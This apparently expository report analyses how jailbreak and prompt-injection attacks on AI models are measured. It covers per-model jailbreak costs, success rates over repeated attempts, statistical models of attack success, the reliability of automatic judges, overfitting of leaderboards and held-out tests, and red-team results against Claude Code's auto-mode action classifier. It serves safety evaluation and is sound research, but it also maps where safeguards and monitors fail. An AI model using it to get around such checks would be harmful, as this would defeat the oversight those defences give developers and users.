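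| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |

The last two figures are statistical lower limits that assume a universal jailbreak exists. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random attacks means that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work, compared with 6.3% for Grok 4.5. Although Grok 4.5 is newer than Grok 4.3 and resisted the biological attacks that had worked on it, it was at least as vulnerable in the other four areas. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the prices are already becoming dated.

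The prices are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay. The $58 is the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found, but a real attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of a search that stops at the first reliable jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before success × attempts per attack

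This estimate counts near-identical jailbreaks as less than one each, because a model with ten separate weaknesses is easier to break than one with a single weakness in ten versions. It also includes about 100 attempts to confirm that a promising attack is reliable. The estimate for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area was $206, while FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24. An attacker who skipped the quick first screening would pay $954. The different methods ranked the models in the same order.

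Other choices bias the price estimates in both directions. The automatic judges missed about 24% of the successes that people had identified in a sample, so the team probably undercounted jailbreaks and overestimated the cost of finding one. But the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which makes the search look cheaper than it would be for most people. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, so the two models that resisted the attacks tested may be much less secure against adaptive ones.

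The formula counts only API fees, so it measures the strength of the safeguards but not the effect of limits on users. Bans could raise the price considerably. Suppose a search takes 10,000 attempts at 1 cent each, or $100 in fees. If the service flags 10% of attempts and closes an account at the tenth flag, the attacker goes through about 100 accounts. At $5 an account, the total rises to $600. A developer could estimate this total for its own service because it knows its flag rate and ban rules, which outside testers usually don't know.

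Price alone does not show how much damage a jailbreak could do. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. A cheap jailbreak that reveals little might then rank below an expensive one that gives substantial help with a weapon.

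Limits on users also protect only the service that imposes them. An attacker whom Anthropic bans can try Google, so the difficulty of causing harm depends largely on the sufficiently capable model that is easiest to break. FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily found version of the attacks it lists should reliably produce dangerous help. The standard covers the same five areas as the comparison, and developers can meet it with defences that their competitors already use. FAR.AI stresses that passing would not prove a model secure, but suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

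## Do repeated attempts keep the same chance of success?

The calculations for bans, rate limits and search costs assume that an attack has the same chance of success on every attempt. We can check this assumption when a developer publishes success rates for different numbers of attempts. If it holds and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts should be 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the success rate for a single attempt.

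### Published rates against the formula

Most of the available figures come from Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the attacks came from an online contest in which thousands of experts refined their methods against leading models. Gray Swan kept the attacks that had worked on several models.

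A newer Gray Swan test uses 1,130 stored attacks and 28 scenarios, in which a successful attack could leak private data, destroy files or move money. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, gives results for one attempt and for 15. Gray Swan's adaptive attacker gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The table compares all these results with the formula.

| Model and type of attack | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
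|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, stored attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, stored attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer stored attacks | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer stored attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer stored attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, adaptive attacker in coding | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |

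All six measured rates are below the formula's prediction. For Opus 5, rounding explains only part of the gap, since even a single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2% after 15 attempts. The gap tends to widen with more attempts. In the first test of Opus 4.5, attempts against targets that had not yet failed succeeded about 4% of the time on average during the first ten attempts, but only about 0.65% of the time over the next 90.

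This pattern would arise if some targets were harder than others, and the adaptive attacker's results suggest that the differences in difficulty can be large. That attacker did much worse than the formula predicts, although an attacker that learns should do better, so whatever it learned did not make up for the difficulty of the remaining scenarios.

A simple pattern reproduces the three figures for stored attacks on Opus 4.5. If 37% of the targets resist every attack in the collection, and each of the others fails with a probability of about 7.5% per attempt, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three figures are too few to confirm this pattern, but they are consistent with a success rate that has almost stopped rising by 100 attempts. If so, the limit may depend as much on the collection of attacks as on the model, and a new kind of attack could raise it.

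Comparisons between models also depend on the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 15 times as likely as Opus 5 to fail on a single attempt, but ten times as likely to fail at least once in 15 attempts. Anthropic's own models had no extra safeguards in this test, while other companies' models ran on their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Both companies have since released newer models. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the same test.

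### When one scenario accounts for every failure

The adaptive attacker's tests of Opus 5 show that an average success rate can be misleading. In 14 computer-use scenarios, where the model operates a screen as a person would, the attacker made 2,800 attempts and about 15 succeeded, or 0.54%. At that rate, the formula predicts that the attacker will succeed at least once within 200 attempts in 66% of scenarios. All the successes came from just one of the 14 scenarios.

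The success rate in that scenario was therefore about 7.5%, which would give an attacker a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In the other 13 scenarios, 2,600 attempts produced no success. A company whose product resembled the weak scenario would face about 14 times the published risk per attempt, while one whose product resembled the others might face almost none.

The older Opus 4.8 had a similar problem in coding. With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in each of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, but 17 scenarios had none. Without extended thinking, 17.44% of attempts succeeded, and only two scenarios had no successes.

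### How much the setting matters

VentureBeat compared results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, none of the attacks succeeded within 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. In a graphical environment, the success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. If this test had 14 scenarios, like the one for Opus 5, then 78.6% and 57.1% correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios.

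Opus 5 was instead more vulnerable in coding, where the adaptive attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios, compared with one of 14 in computer use. Gray Swan's attacker had changed between the two models, so the figures do not show that coding became less safe. But a developer cannot assume that the safest setting for one model will be the safest for the next.

An attack's chance of success also depends on its route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed instructions directly into the chat, but failed more often when the instructions arrived through tools or outside content. A single success rate for a model averages over these differences, so it depends on how many scenarios of each kind the testers included.

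Safeguards can also look more effective on one attempt than on many. In the computer-use test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, safeguards lowered the attack success rate on a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, the rate was 92.9% with safeguards and 85.7% without them. The difference is one scenario out of 14, so the safeguards probably did not make matters worse, but the results show no sign that they helped against a persistent attacker. Safeguards reduced the per-attempt rate much more in Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.8, from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat.

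Opus 5 did better still in the browser, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable to the same attacker.

### Does the exponent stay fixed?

Success rises more slowly than the formula predicts because some requests are harder than others, but forecasting the curve beyond the data requires knowing how difficulty varies. In the Beta model, the share of requests with no success after N attempts eventually falls as a power law with a fixed exponent. Biroli argues that the exponent keeps rising instead.

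The disagreement is about the hardest requests. Biroli writes the success rate of a request as e^(−E), where E acts as a barrier that the attack has to overcome. If E follows a bell curve across requests, the success rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The share of requests that survive N attempts is then approximately

average over all requests of exp(−N × e^(−E))

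Biroli's fit for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has a mean barrier of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. Under that fit, 45% of requests have a success rate below 1 in 100, 7.7% below 1 in 1,000, 0.31% below 1 in 10,000 and 0.003% below 1 in 100,000. Each tenfold drop in the success rate leaves a smaller fraction of the remaining requests than the drop before it. Under a Beta distribution, each tenfold drop among very low rates leaves the same fraction, so the share of very hard requests shrinks more slowly.

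If extremely hard requests are as rare as the log-normal distribution implies, an attacker works through them faster at large N. With a mean barrier of m and a standard deviation of s, the exponent eventually grows roughly as

(ln N − m) / s²

It has no final value, and increases by the same amount with every tenfold rise in attempts.

Biroli tested the idea on three Qwen models, one Llama model and one Gemma model, all open and with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the evidence comes from two of the Qwen models. For each of these, Biroli took 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, made 100 random variations of every request and collected 300 answers to every variation, or 12 million answers per model. A separate run collected one answer to each of 10,000 new variations of every request. For the other three models, Biroli used only 100 requests and a much smaller grid of variations and answers.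 Biroli estimated the curve from the first 100 variations and used the separate run to check its predictions up to 10,000 variations.

The table shows the exponent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as scored by the stricter of two automatic judges.

| Attempts per request | Measured exponent | Biroli's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
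| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

A tenfold increase in attempts leaves 58% of the surviving requests unbroken if the exponent is 0.24, but only 22% if it is 0.65. A forecast that fixes the exponent too early will therefore understate the risk. Suppose that 30% of requests survive 100 attempts. With the exponent fixed at 0.24, about 13% would survive 3,000 attempts. If the exponent rises as in the table, only about 6.5% would, so the forecast would be twice the true figure.

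Biroli's curve was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models when predicting the surviving share between 100 and 10,000 attempts. The Beta model was off by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 on the larger. Biroli's curve also predicted better than the Beta model when the stricter judge graded the answers, and when Biroli counted only answers that both judges marked as harmful.

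The difference between the two curves sometimes has little practical importance. On the smaller Qwen model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when the model still resisted fewer than one request in 1,000. At that point, an operator would hardly care which curve was right. The difference matters more for a model that still resists a sizeable share of requests after many attempts.

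Some evidence suggests that the log-normal curve can also rise too fast. With the more lenient judge, Biroli's published fit for the larger Qwen model implies an exponent of about 0.9 at 1,000 attempts, but the measured exponent was 0.74. For Opus 4.5, a Beta curve that matches the published success rates at one and ten attempts predicts 85% at 100 attempts, and a log-normal curve predicts about 90%, but the measured rate was 63%. Both curves overestimated the risk, perhaps because a fixed collection of attacks, unlike random variations, runs out of new approaches.

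Both judges in Biroli's experiment made many mistakes. Biroli read 500 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts and estimated that 14% of the answers the lenient judge marked harmful really were, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. Of 96 usable answers that both judges had marked harmless, three were harmful. Both judges marked about 95% of the 4 million answers in the run harmless, so if 3% of those were in fact harmful, the judges missed about four times as many harmful answers as they caught. The exponents therefore describe success as the judges scored it, and could differ if a person decided which answers were harmful.

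The main experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent a request inside the model, which requires access to the model itself. On the smaller Qwen model, random changes to the text produced the same kind of curve with different values. Biroli did not test attacks that rephrase a request or learn from earlier answers, and could not run the experiment on leading commercial models.

### A sudden bend in the curve

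Halder and colleagues propose a larger departure from the power law. They compared plain harmful requests with requests to which they had added text designed to weaken the model's safeguards. For the stronger attacks, the surviving share after N attempts follows

C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where C, ν and μ are constants. The first part, C × N^(−ν), is the familiar power law. The last part depends on the hardest request to break. If even that request has some minimum chance of failure on every attempt, μ is approximately equal to that chance. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and only the power law remains.

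A small minimum failure rate has little effect at first. At 0.1%, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would see almost nothing unusual, although practically every request would fail by 10,000.

Whether the bend appears depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model's safety training. In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from the power law under attack, while the better-defended GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it. The added text apparently still had little effect on some requests to GPT-Turbo-4.5.

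Biroli suggests that such a bend can come from testing too few requests. A test with 400 requests always has a hardest one. Once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the average depends on that single request, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially. The curve then bends, even if it would have continued smoothly in a larger test that included harder requests.

In Biroli's data for the smaller Qwen model, the bend appeared after about 100 attempts with the lenient judge, and the exponent jumped from about 2 to about 100. With the stricter judge, the fitted curve bends at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment. When Biroli repeated the calculation with random subsets of the requests, the bend appeared later for larger subsets, as expected if the size of the test causes it.

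This explains the bend in Biroli's own data, but it does not show that Halder and colleagues were wrong. Halder's attack used text chosen to push the model towards harmful answers, while Biroli's used random noise, so a real minimum failure rate is more plausible in Halder's case. A lenient judge could also create an apparent minimum. On the 20 hardest requests, the lenient judge wrongly marked about 1.4% of answers as harmful, so each of those requests appeared to have a small chance of failing on every attempt.

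Testing more requests would help show what causes the bend. If it comes from the small size of the test, it should keep moving to larger N as testers add requests from the same source. If every request has a minimum failure rate, the bend should eventually stop moving. The cause matters to a developer who wants to predict results for untested requests. It makes no difference for the requests already in the test, because even the hardest one will soon fail.

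### When attempts are not new draws

All of these curves assume that each attempt gives the attacker a fresh chance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one of their own experiments in *Depth, Not Breadth* did not meet this condition. The attack sent identical text every time to a target model set to answer without randomness, so the 100 attempts at each request were in effect the same attempt repeated, apart from small accidental differences in how the computer processed them.

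The mistake was hard to notice because every stored answer was a genuine answer from the model. The usual calculation could not reveal it either. If k of M stored answers are harmful, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With five harmful answers among 100, a selection of ten has a 42% chance of including at least one. This is correct arithmetic about the stored answers wherever they came from. It predicts an attacker's success only if the answers came from separate attempts.

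Zhang and colleagues made the target's answers random and reran all the tests. To check for repeated answers, they recommended dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts, then taking the median over all requests. A median near 1 means the answers differ, while a median near 0.01 after 100 attempts means they are practically all copies. In their corrected main experiments, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00.

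A sound experiment can still produce a low value, because a filter may return the same standard refusal whenever it blocks a request. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a low value as a warning to investigate. A high value doesn't prove that the attempts are independent, since a model can word its refusal in 100 different ways while making effectively the same decision each time. The check detects outright duplication, but testers still need the success counts for each request to see how strongly the attempts are related.

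The design of a defence also affects whether a repeated attempt is a new draw. Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE, a defence that asks the model to judge a request as part of answering it, with a separate classifier that screens the request beforehand. They tested both on Gemma-2-9B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests.

| Defence | Individual attempts stopped | Formula after 100 attempts | Requests broken after 100 attempts |
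|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 18% | 12 of 100 |
| Separate classifier | 95.6% | 99% | 10 of 100 |

The classifier let through about 20 times as many individual attempts as SAGE, but slightly fewer requests eventually got through. It makes the same decision whenever it receives the same text, so its failures are concentrated on the few requests it misjudges. With SAGE, the model makes a new judgment on every attempt, so a request it usually refuses may eventually get through. Someone who compared only the share of individual attempts stopped would choose SAGE, although it protected no more of the requests against a persistent attacker.

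A fixed decision helps only while the attacker keeps sending the same text. In a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests that got past a classifier rose from 13 to 57 out of 100 when the attacker varied the text. Zhang and colleagues recommend separating the screening from the answering, but they did not measure how much this would slow the service or how many harmless requests it would block.

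### The assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge with only one target. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an email assistant with access to a secret and invited people to extract it by sending messages. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing credentials, changing its own files or running commands in response to an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret. The challenge cost Irarrázaval $500 in model usage, and Google suspended the email account because it received too many messages.

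The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.05% on the chance of success per attempt. At that rate, another 1,000 similar emails would have a 39% chance of extracting the secret at least once, and another 6,000 would have a 95% chance. The bound also assumes that the 6,000 attempts were independent, but participants made three each on average, and one person's attempts probably resembled each other. If each person counts as a single trial, the upper bound rises to 0.15% per person.

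These ceilings apply only to this assistant and to people like those who took part. In the graphical test that VentureBeat described, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the same model. At that rate, Irarrázaval's challenge would have produced more than 1,000 leaks. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so it must come from the settings, the rules given to the assistant or the skill of the attackers.

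An attacker's skill alone can make a large difference to the success rate. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. A public challenge may fail to attract the most capable attackers, since anyone with a valuable new technique has a reason to keep it private. Willison thinks developers' training against prompt injection is working, but still advises against deploying an assistant where one successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

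## How much can a developer or attacker learn from each answer?

Someone who sends random variations of a request learns only which ones worked. A developer who submits models to a hidden test learns more, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Developers in the replications and Kaggle competitions rarely exploited this information enough to matter. Research on adaptive data analysis, in which people choose each question about a data set based on earlier answers, examines how much damage they could do if they tried.

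### Overfitting a test that nobody can see

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 random lists of answers. The scores should average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The competitor then reverses every answer in each list that scored below 50%, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The lists now average about 50.4%.

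The competitor then combines the 400 lists into one by taking a majority vote on each question. On average, 201.6 lists are right about a given question, with a standard deviation of 10, so the combined list scores about 56% on the reused test. It would score 50% on fresh questions, because the competitor has learned only about the hidden labels of the reused test.

Blum and Hardt introduced a slightly weaker form of this attack, which drops the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. It would reach about 54.5% here. They proved that the gain from k lists on n questions is on the order of √(k/n). With reversal, the gain is roughly √(k/n)/π when k is much smaller than n.

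| Random lists submitted | Score on the reused test | Score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 50% |
| 400 | 56% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 63% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 50% |

Rounding the scores does not prevent the attack. Blum and Hardt's proof still holds when the published scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 questions. If the organiser rounded to the nearest whole point, about two thirds of the lists would show exactly 50%. The competitor could discard those and still reach about 57% by combining the rest, slightly better than before because the discarded lists contributed mostly noise.

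The Ladder, which publishes a score only when it clearly beats the previous best, works much better. On average, only six or seven of 400 random lists would set a new record, even if any improvement counted, so the competitor has little to combine. When Blum and Hardt simulated an attack that used only the record-setting lists, the Ladder's score was wrong by no more than the luck of the best single list would explain. For 400 lists and 10,000 questions, that luck is worth about 1.5 points.

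### The price of choosing questions along the way

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues asked how large a data set must be to answer k questions accurately. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the required size grows only as log k. If the analyst chooses them adaptively and receives exact averages, the required size can grow in proportion to k, as the majority-vote attack shows. They proved that adding random noise to each answer reduces this growth to about √k.

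The square root comes from differential privacy. If no single test example can noticeably change the answers, a developer cannot use them to find models that suit those particular examples. Under advanced composition, the total ε of k answers grows roughly as √k, so keeping the total fixed requires each answer's ε to be proportional to 1/√k. The noise in an average over n examples is typically about 1/(nε), which then becomes proportional to √k/n. To keep the noise from growing, n has to increase in proportion to √k.

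The table shows how many times larger the test set must be than for 100 questions, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Questions | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, noisy answers | Adaptive, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 100 | 10,000 |

Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, established the matching lower bound, the limit of about n² adaptive questions that the Ladder avoids. According to Dwork and colleagues, a method that accurately answers more questions than this must take time exponential in the number of features in the data. They also found a method for which the amount of data needed grows only as a power of log k, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible data points, which is about 10^30 for 100 yes-or-no features. For practical methods that answer every question, then,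 √k is close to the best possible.

Developers need much less extra data if they look at their scores less often. If they ask k questions in r rounds, and use earlier answers only to choose the next round, the amount of data they need grows as r × log k. A developer who tests 1,000 models in three batches needs roughly three times as much data as one who fixes all 1,000 in advance.

### Counting what the answers reveal

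An organiser can also reveal less with each answer. In a second paper, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measured what an analyst has learned by counting the different sequences of answers that the analyst could have received. If there are H possible sequences, the union bound has to cover at most H final models, as in the proof for the Ladder. The test score of the final model is then within τ of its true score, except with probability q, if the test has at least this many examples:

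n = ln(2H/q) / (2τ²)

The table applies the formula to an error of one percentage point and a 5% chance of exceeding it.

| What the developer sees | Possible sequences | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 18,400 |
| 100 pass-or-fail answers, at most three of them fails | 166,751 | 78,600 |
| 100 pass-or-fail answers | 1.3 × 10^30 | 365,000 |
| 100 exact scores | about 10^690 | 8 million |

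These sizes are sufficient but not always necessary. Against the majority-vote attack, about 100,000 examples would keep the error from 100 exact scores to one point. But the formula holds for every possible strategy, and it shows why few extra examples are needed when answers other than "pass" are rare, since a developer who almost always hears "pass" learns little from hearing it again.

Similar arithmetic applies to someone searching for a way past a safeguard. Suppose exactly one of a million candidate attacks works. If each refusal rules out only the attempt that caused it, the attacker needs about 500,000 attempts on average. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 answers are enough. Real searches fall in between, and a service can slow them down by giving the same uninformative refusal every time.

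### A held-out set that developers can reuse

Dwork and colleagues used the idea that rare answers are cheap to design a held-out test set that developers can consult many times. A program called Thresholdout stands between the developer and the held-out data. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget. The developer can use the training data freely but never sees the held-out data.
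2. The developer submits a question, such as how accurate a model is. The program calculates the answer on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two answers differ by less than the threshold, the program returns the training answer. It adds random noise to the comparison, so that the developer cannot find out exactly where the threshold lies.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out answer with noise added, and subtracts one from the budget.
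5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is four percentage points. If a model scores 71% on the training data and 70% on the held-out data, the program returns 71% and the budget is unchanged. If a model scores 80% and 72%, it has probably overfitted to the training data. The program then returns something close to 72%, and the developer has one fewer correction left.

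In privacy theory, every answer normally uses up part of a limit, but here it is mainly disagreements that do. The held-out set must grow with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the number of disagreements allowed. The number of questions a developer can ask is therefore exponential in the size of the set, as long as the number of disagreements stays well below the square of that size.

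Dwork and colleagues tested the program on artificial data with 10,000 features, none of which was related to the labels. An analyst selected features that correlated with the labels in both the training and the held-out data, which had 10,000 examples each, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. This classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the ordinary held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst intended no harm but had in effect repeated the majority-vote attack by using the held-out data both to choose the features and to test the classifier.

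With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy, which was the threshold in that experiment. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 features that actually predicted the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier. They used a smaller threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the experiment shows that the method can work in practice but does not test the formal guarantee.

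An error of four percentage points may be acceptable when measuring accuracy, but it is far too large for a refusal test with a failure rate of 0.5%. The held-out set must grow in proportion to 1/τ², where τ is the permitted error. For 1,000 questions at 95% confidence, limiting the error to 0.1 percentage points would take about 10 million examples, before accounting for the constants and the budget. A safety team could still use the method to detect large failures of a defence on new attacks, but not to certify a very low failure rate.

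### When many models can be best

The Ladder and the majority-vote attack both involve a test with one overall score. Many tests of language models report a separate result for each task, and Allouah and Duchi showed in September 2026 that the Ladder's protection can disappear if there are enough tasks.

They illustrate the problem with three models on two tasks. The first model has an error rate of 10% on task one and 90% on task two, the second has 40% on both, and the third has 90% on task one and 10% on task two. If the leaderboard weights the tasks equally, the second model beats the first, and the third sets no record. But a user who cares only about task two would prefer the third model. If users can choose their own weights, each model is a new best for someone, so the leaderboard has to reveal something about all three.

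The number of models that can each be best in turn grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi proved that this increases the amount of test data an organiser needs in the worst case. For any fixed number of criteria, the required amount grows as log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant multiple of log k, it grows as √k, as it does when the organiser answers every adaptive question. For a million submissions, log k is only about 14, but the theorem does not specify the constant.

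Even if the leaderboard hides the scores and reveals only which model is approximately best under each choice of weights, the penalty still grows as √k. Restricting the weights helps much more. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the penalty grows as √k only when the number of criteria is about as large as the number of submissions. But a user who cares about a mixture of criteria then gets no reliable ranking.

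Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. They chose two models with complementary weaknesses and built thousands of routers, which send each question to one model or the other at random. They submitted these routers, used the feedback to select the promising ones, and built a final router that followed the majority of those selected on each question. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other three benchmarks.

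The leaderboard gave one of two kinds of feedback. Single-score feedback revealed a router's overall score only if that score set a new record. Richer feedback revealed a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all the tasks and better on at least one. A final router counted as a false winner if it ranked first against the original models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

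| Benchmark | False winners, richer feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any of the 250 trials on each benchmark, so every first place it won was false. The 48.5% average shows that publishing only new records is also unsafe if the leaderboard accepts arbitrarily small improvements. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than 0.5 points cut the false-winner rate to 8.4% with a single score, but only to 66.8% with richer feedback. A larger margin would reduce the rate further but could hide real improvements.

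Allouah and Duchi tested random routers with an attack whose only purpose was to exploit the feedback, and they do not claim that ordinary developers cause this much overfitting. Measuring how often the problem arises in practice would require tracing which comparisons developers use and checking their improvements on fresh data.

### The winner's curse

The best of several test scores tends to overstate a classifier's true performance, even if nobody learns anything between submissions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose a developer tests ten misuse classifiers on 500 attacks each, and every classifier has a true miss rate of 1%. Each should miss about five attacks, but if their errors are independent, the luckiest will miss only about two on average. If the developer reports that classifier's score, its miss rate will appear to be about 0.4%, less than half the true figure.

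*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a correction for developers who search for the best prompt or program to use with a language model. After the search ends, the developer fixes a shortlist of candidates and takes a set of questions that the search did not use. SIREN repeatedly splits these questions into two parts, uses the scores on one part to weight the candidates, and measures the weighted result on the other. It then averages over the splits and calculates a confidence interval without running the search again.

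SIREN was tested in simulations and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with 11 open-weight models. Reporting the winner's own score could overstate its performance and change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default. SIREN's estimates stayed close to the quantity it was designed to estimate.

However, that quantity is a weighted average across the candidates, so it can differ from the winner's own performance. In the main experiments, SIREN weighted each candidate in proportion to e^s, where s is its score between 0 and 1. Two candidates that scored 80% and 70% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the result would be close to a plain average. Other settings put more weight on the winner. A developer who plans to deploy only the winner can avoid the issue by testing that candidate once on fresh questions.

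Private submissions make the winner's curse harder for outsiders to correct. Suppose a public leaderboard lets a developer test 25 equally good versions of a model in private and publish only the highest score. If each score has a standard error of one point and the errors are independent, the published score will be about two points too high on average. Readers see only that score and do not know about the other 24. Allouah and Duchi, citing Singh and colleagues (2025), point out that the commercial value of a high ranking gives developers a reason to game evaluations.

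### Fixed attacks and targeted attacks

A developer can overfit to a set of attacks in the same way. Suppose 24 of 200 stored attacks succeed against a model, a rate of 12%. If the developer blocks each of the 24 separately, the success rate on the stored attacks falls to zero, but new attacks from the same source may still succeed 12% of the time. If the developer instead fixes a general weakness, both rates fall. The developer cannot distinguish these cases by rerunning the stored attacks, and so needs to test the model with attacks that played no part in designing the fix.

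Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, instead of asking the user to approve them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

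The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and unseen attacks combined. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic had fixed more than the particular examples it received. But these combined figures do not show how much better the classifier did on the shared attacks, which Anthropic had used to improve it.

Even tests on unseen attacks may be a poor guide to how a defence holds up against an attacker who studies it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, nor did any against Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. In a similar mode of OpenAI's programming agent, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that they could do harm.

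Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026), reported an attack designed for this system. It succeeded 60–80% of the time on a small sample. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the sample was three sets of five runs, with three, three and four successes.

Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, but they are enough to show that the attack was far more effective than those in the commissioned test. That test had no successes in 720 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the true success rate at about 0.4%. Ten runs of one scenario are probably not independent, and counting each of the 72 scenarios once raises the limit to about 4%. At a true rate of 4%, three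 or more successes would occur less than once in 1,000 sets of five runs.

Both results can be correct because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs estimated how often attacks from a fixed collection succeed, while Rehberger showed that at least one attack outside that collection usually succeeds. The average success rate of a fixed collection, however large, doesn't limit how successful the best attack someone could design would be. Gray Swan's two automated attackers showed a similar gap against Opus 5.

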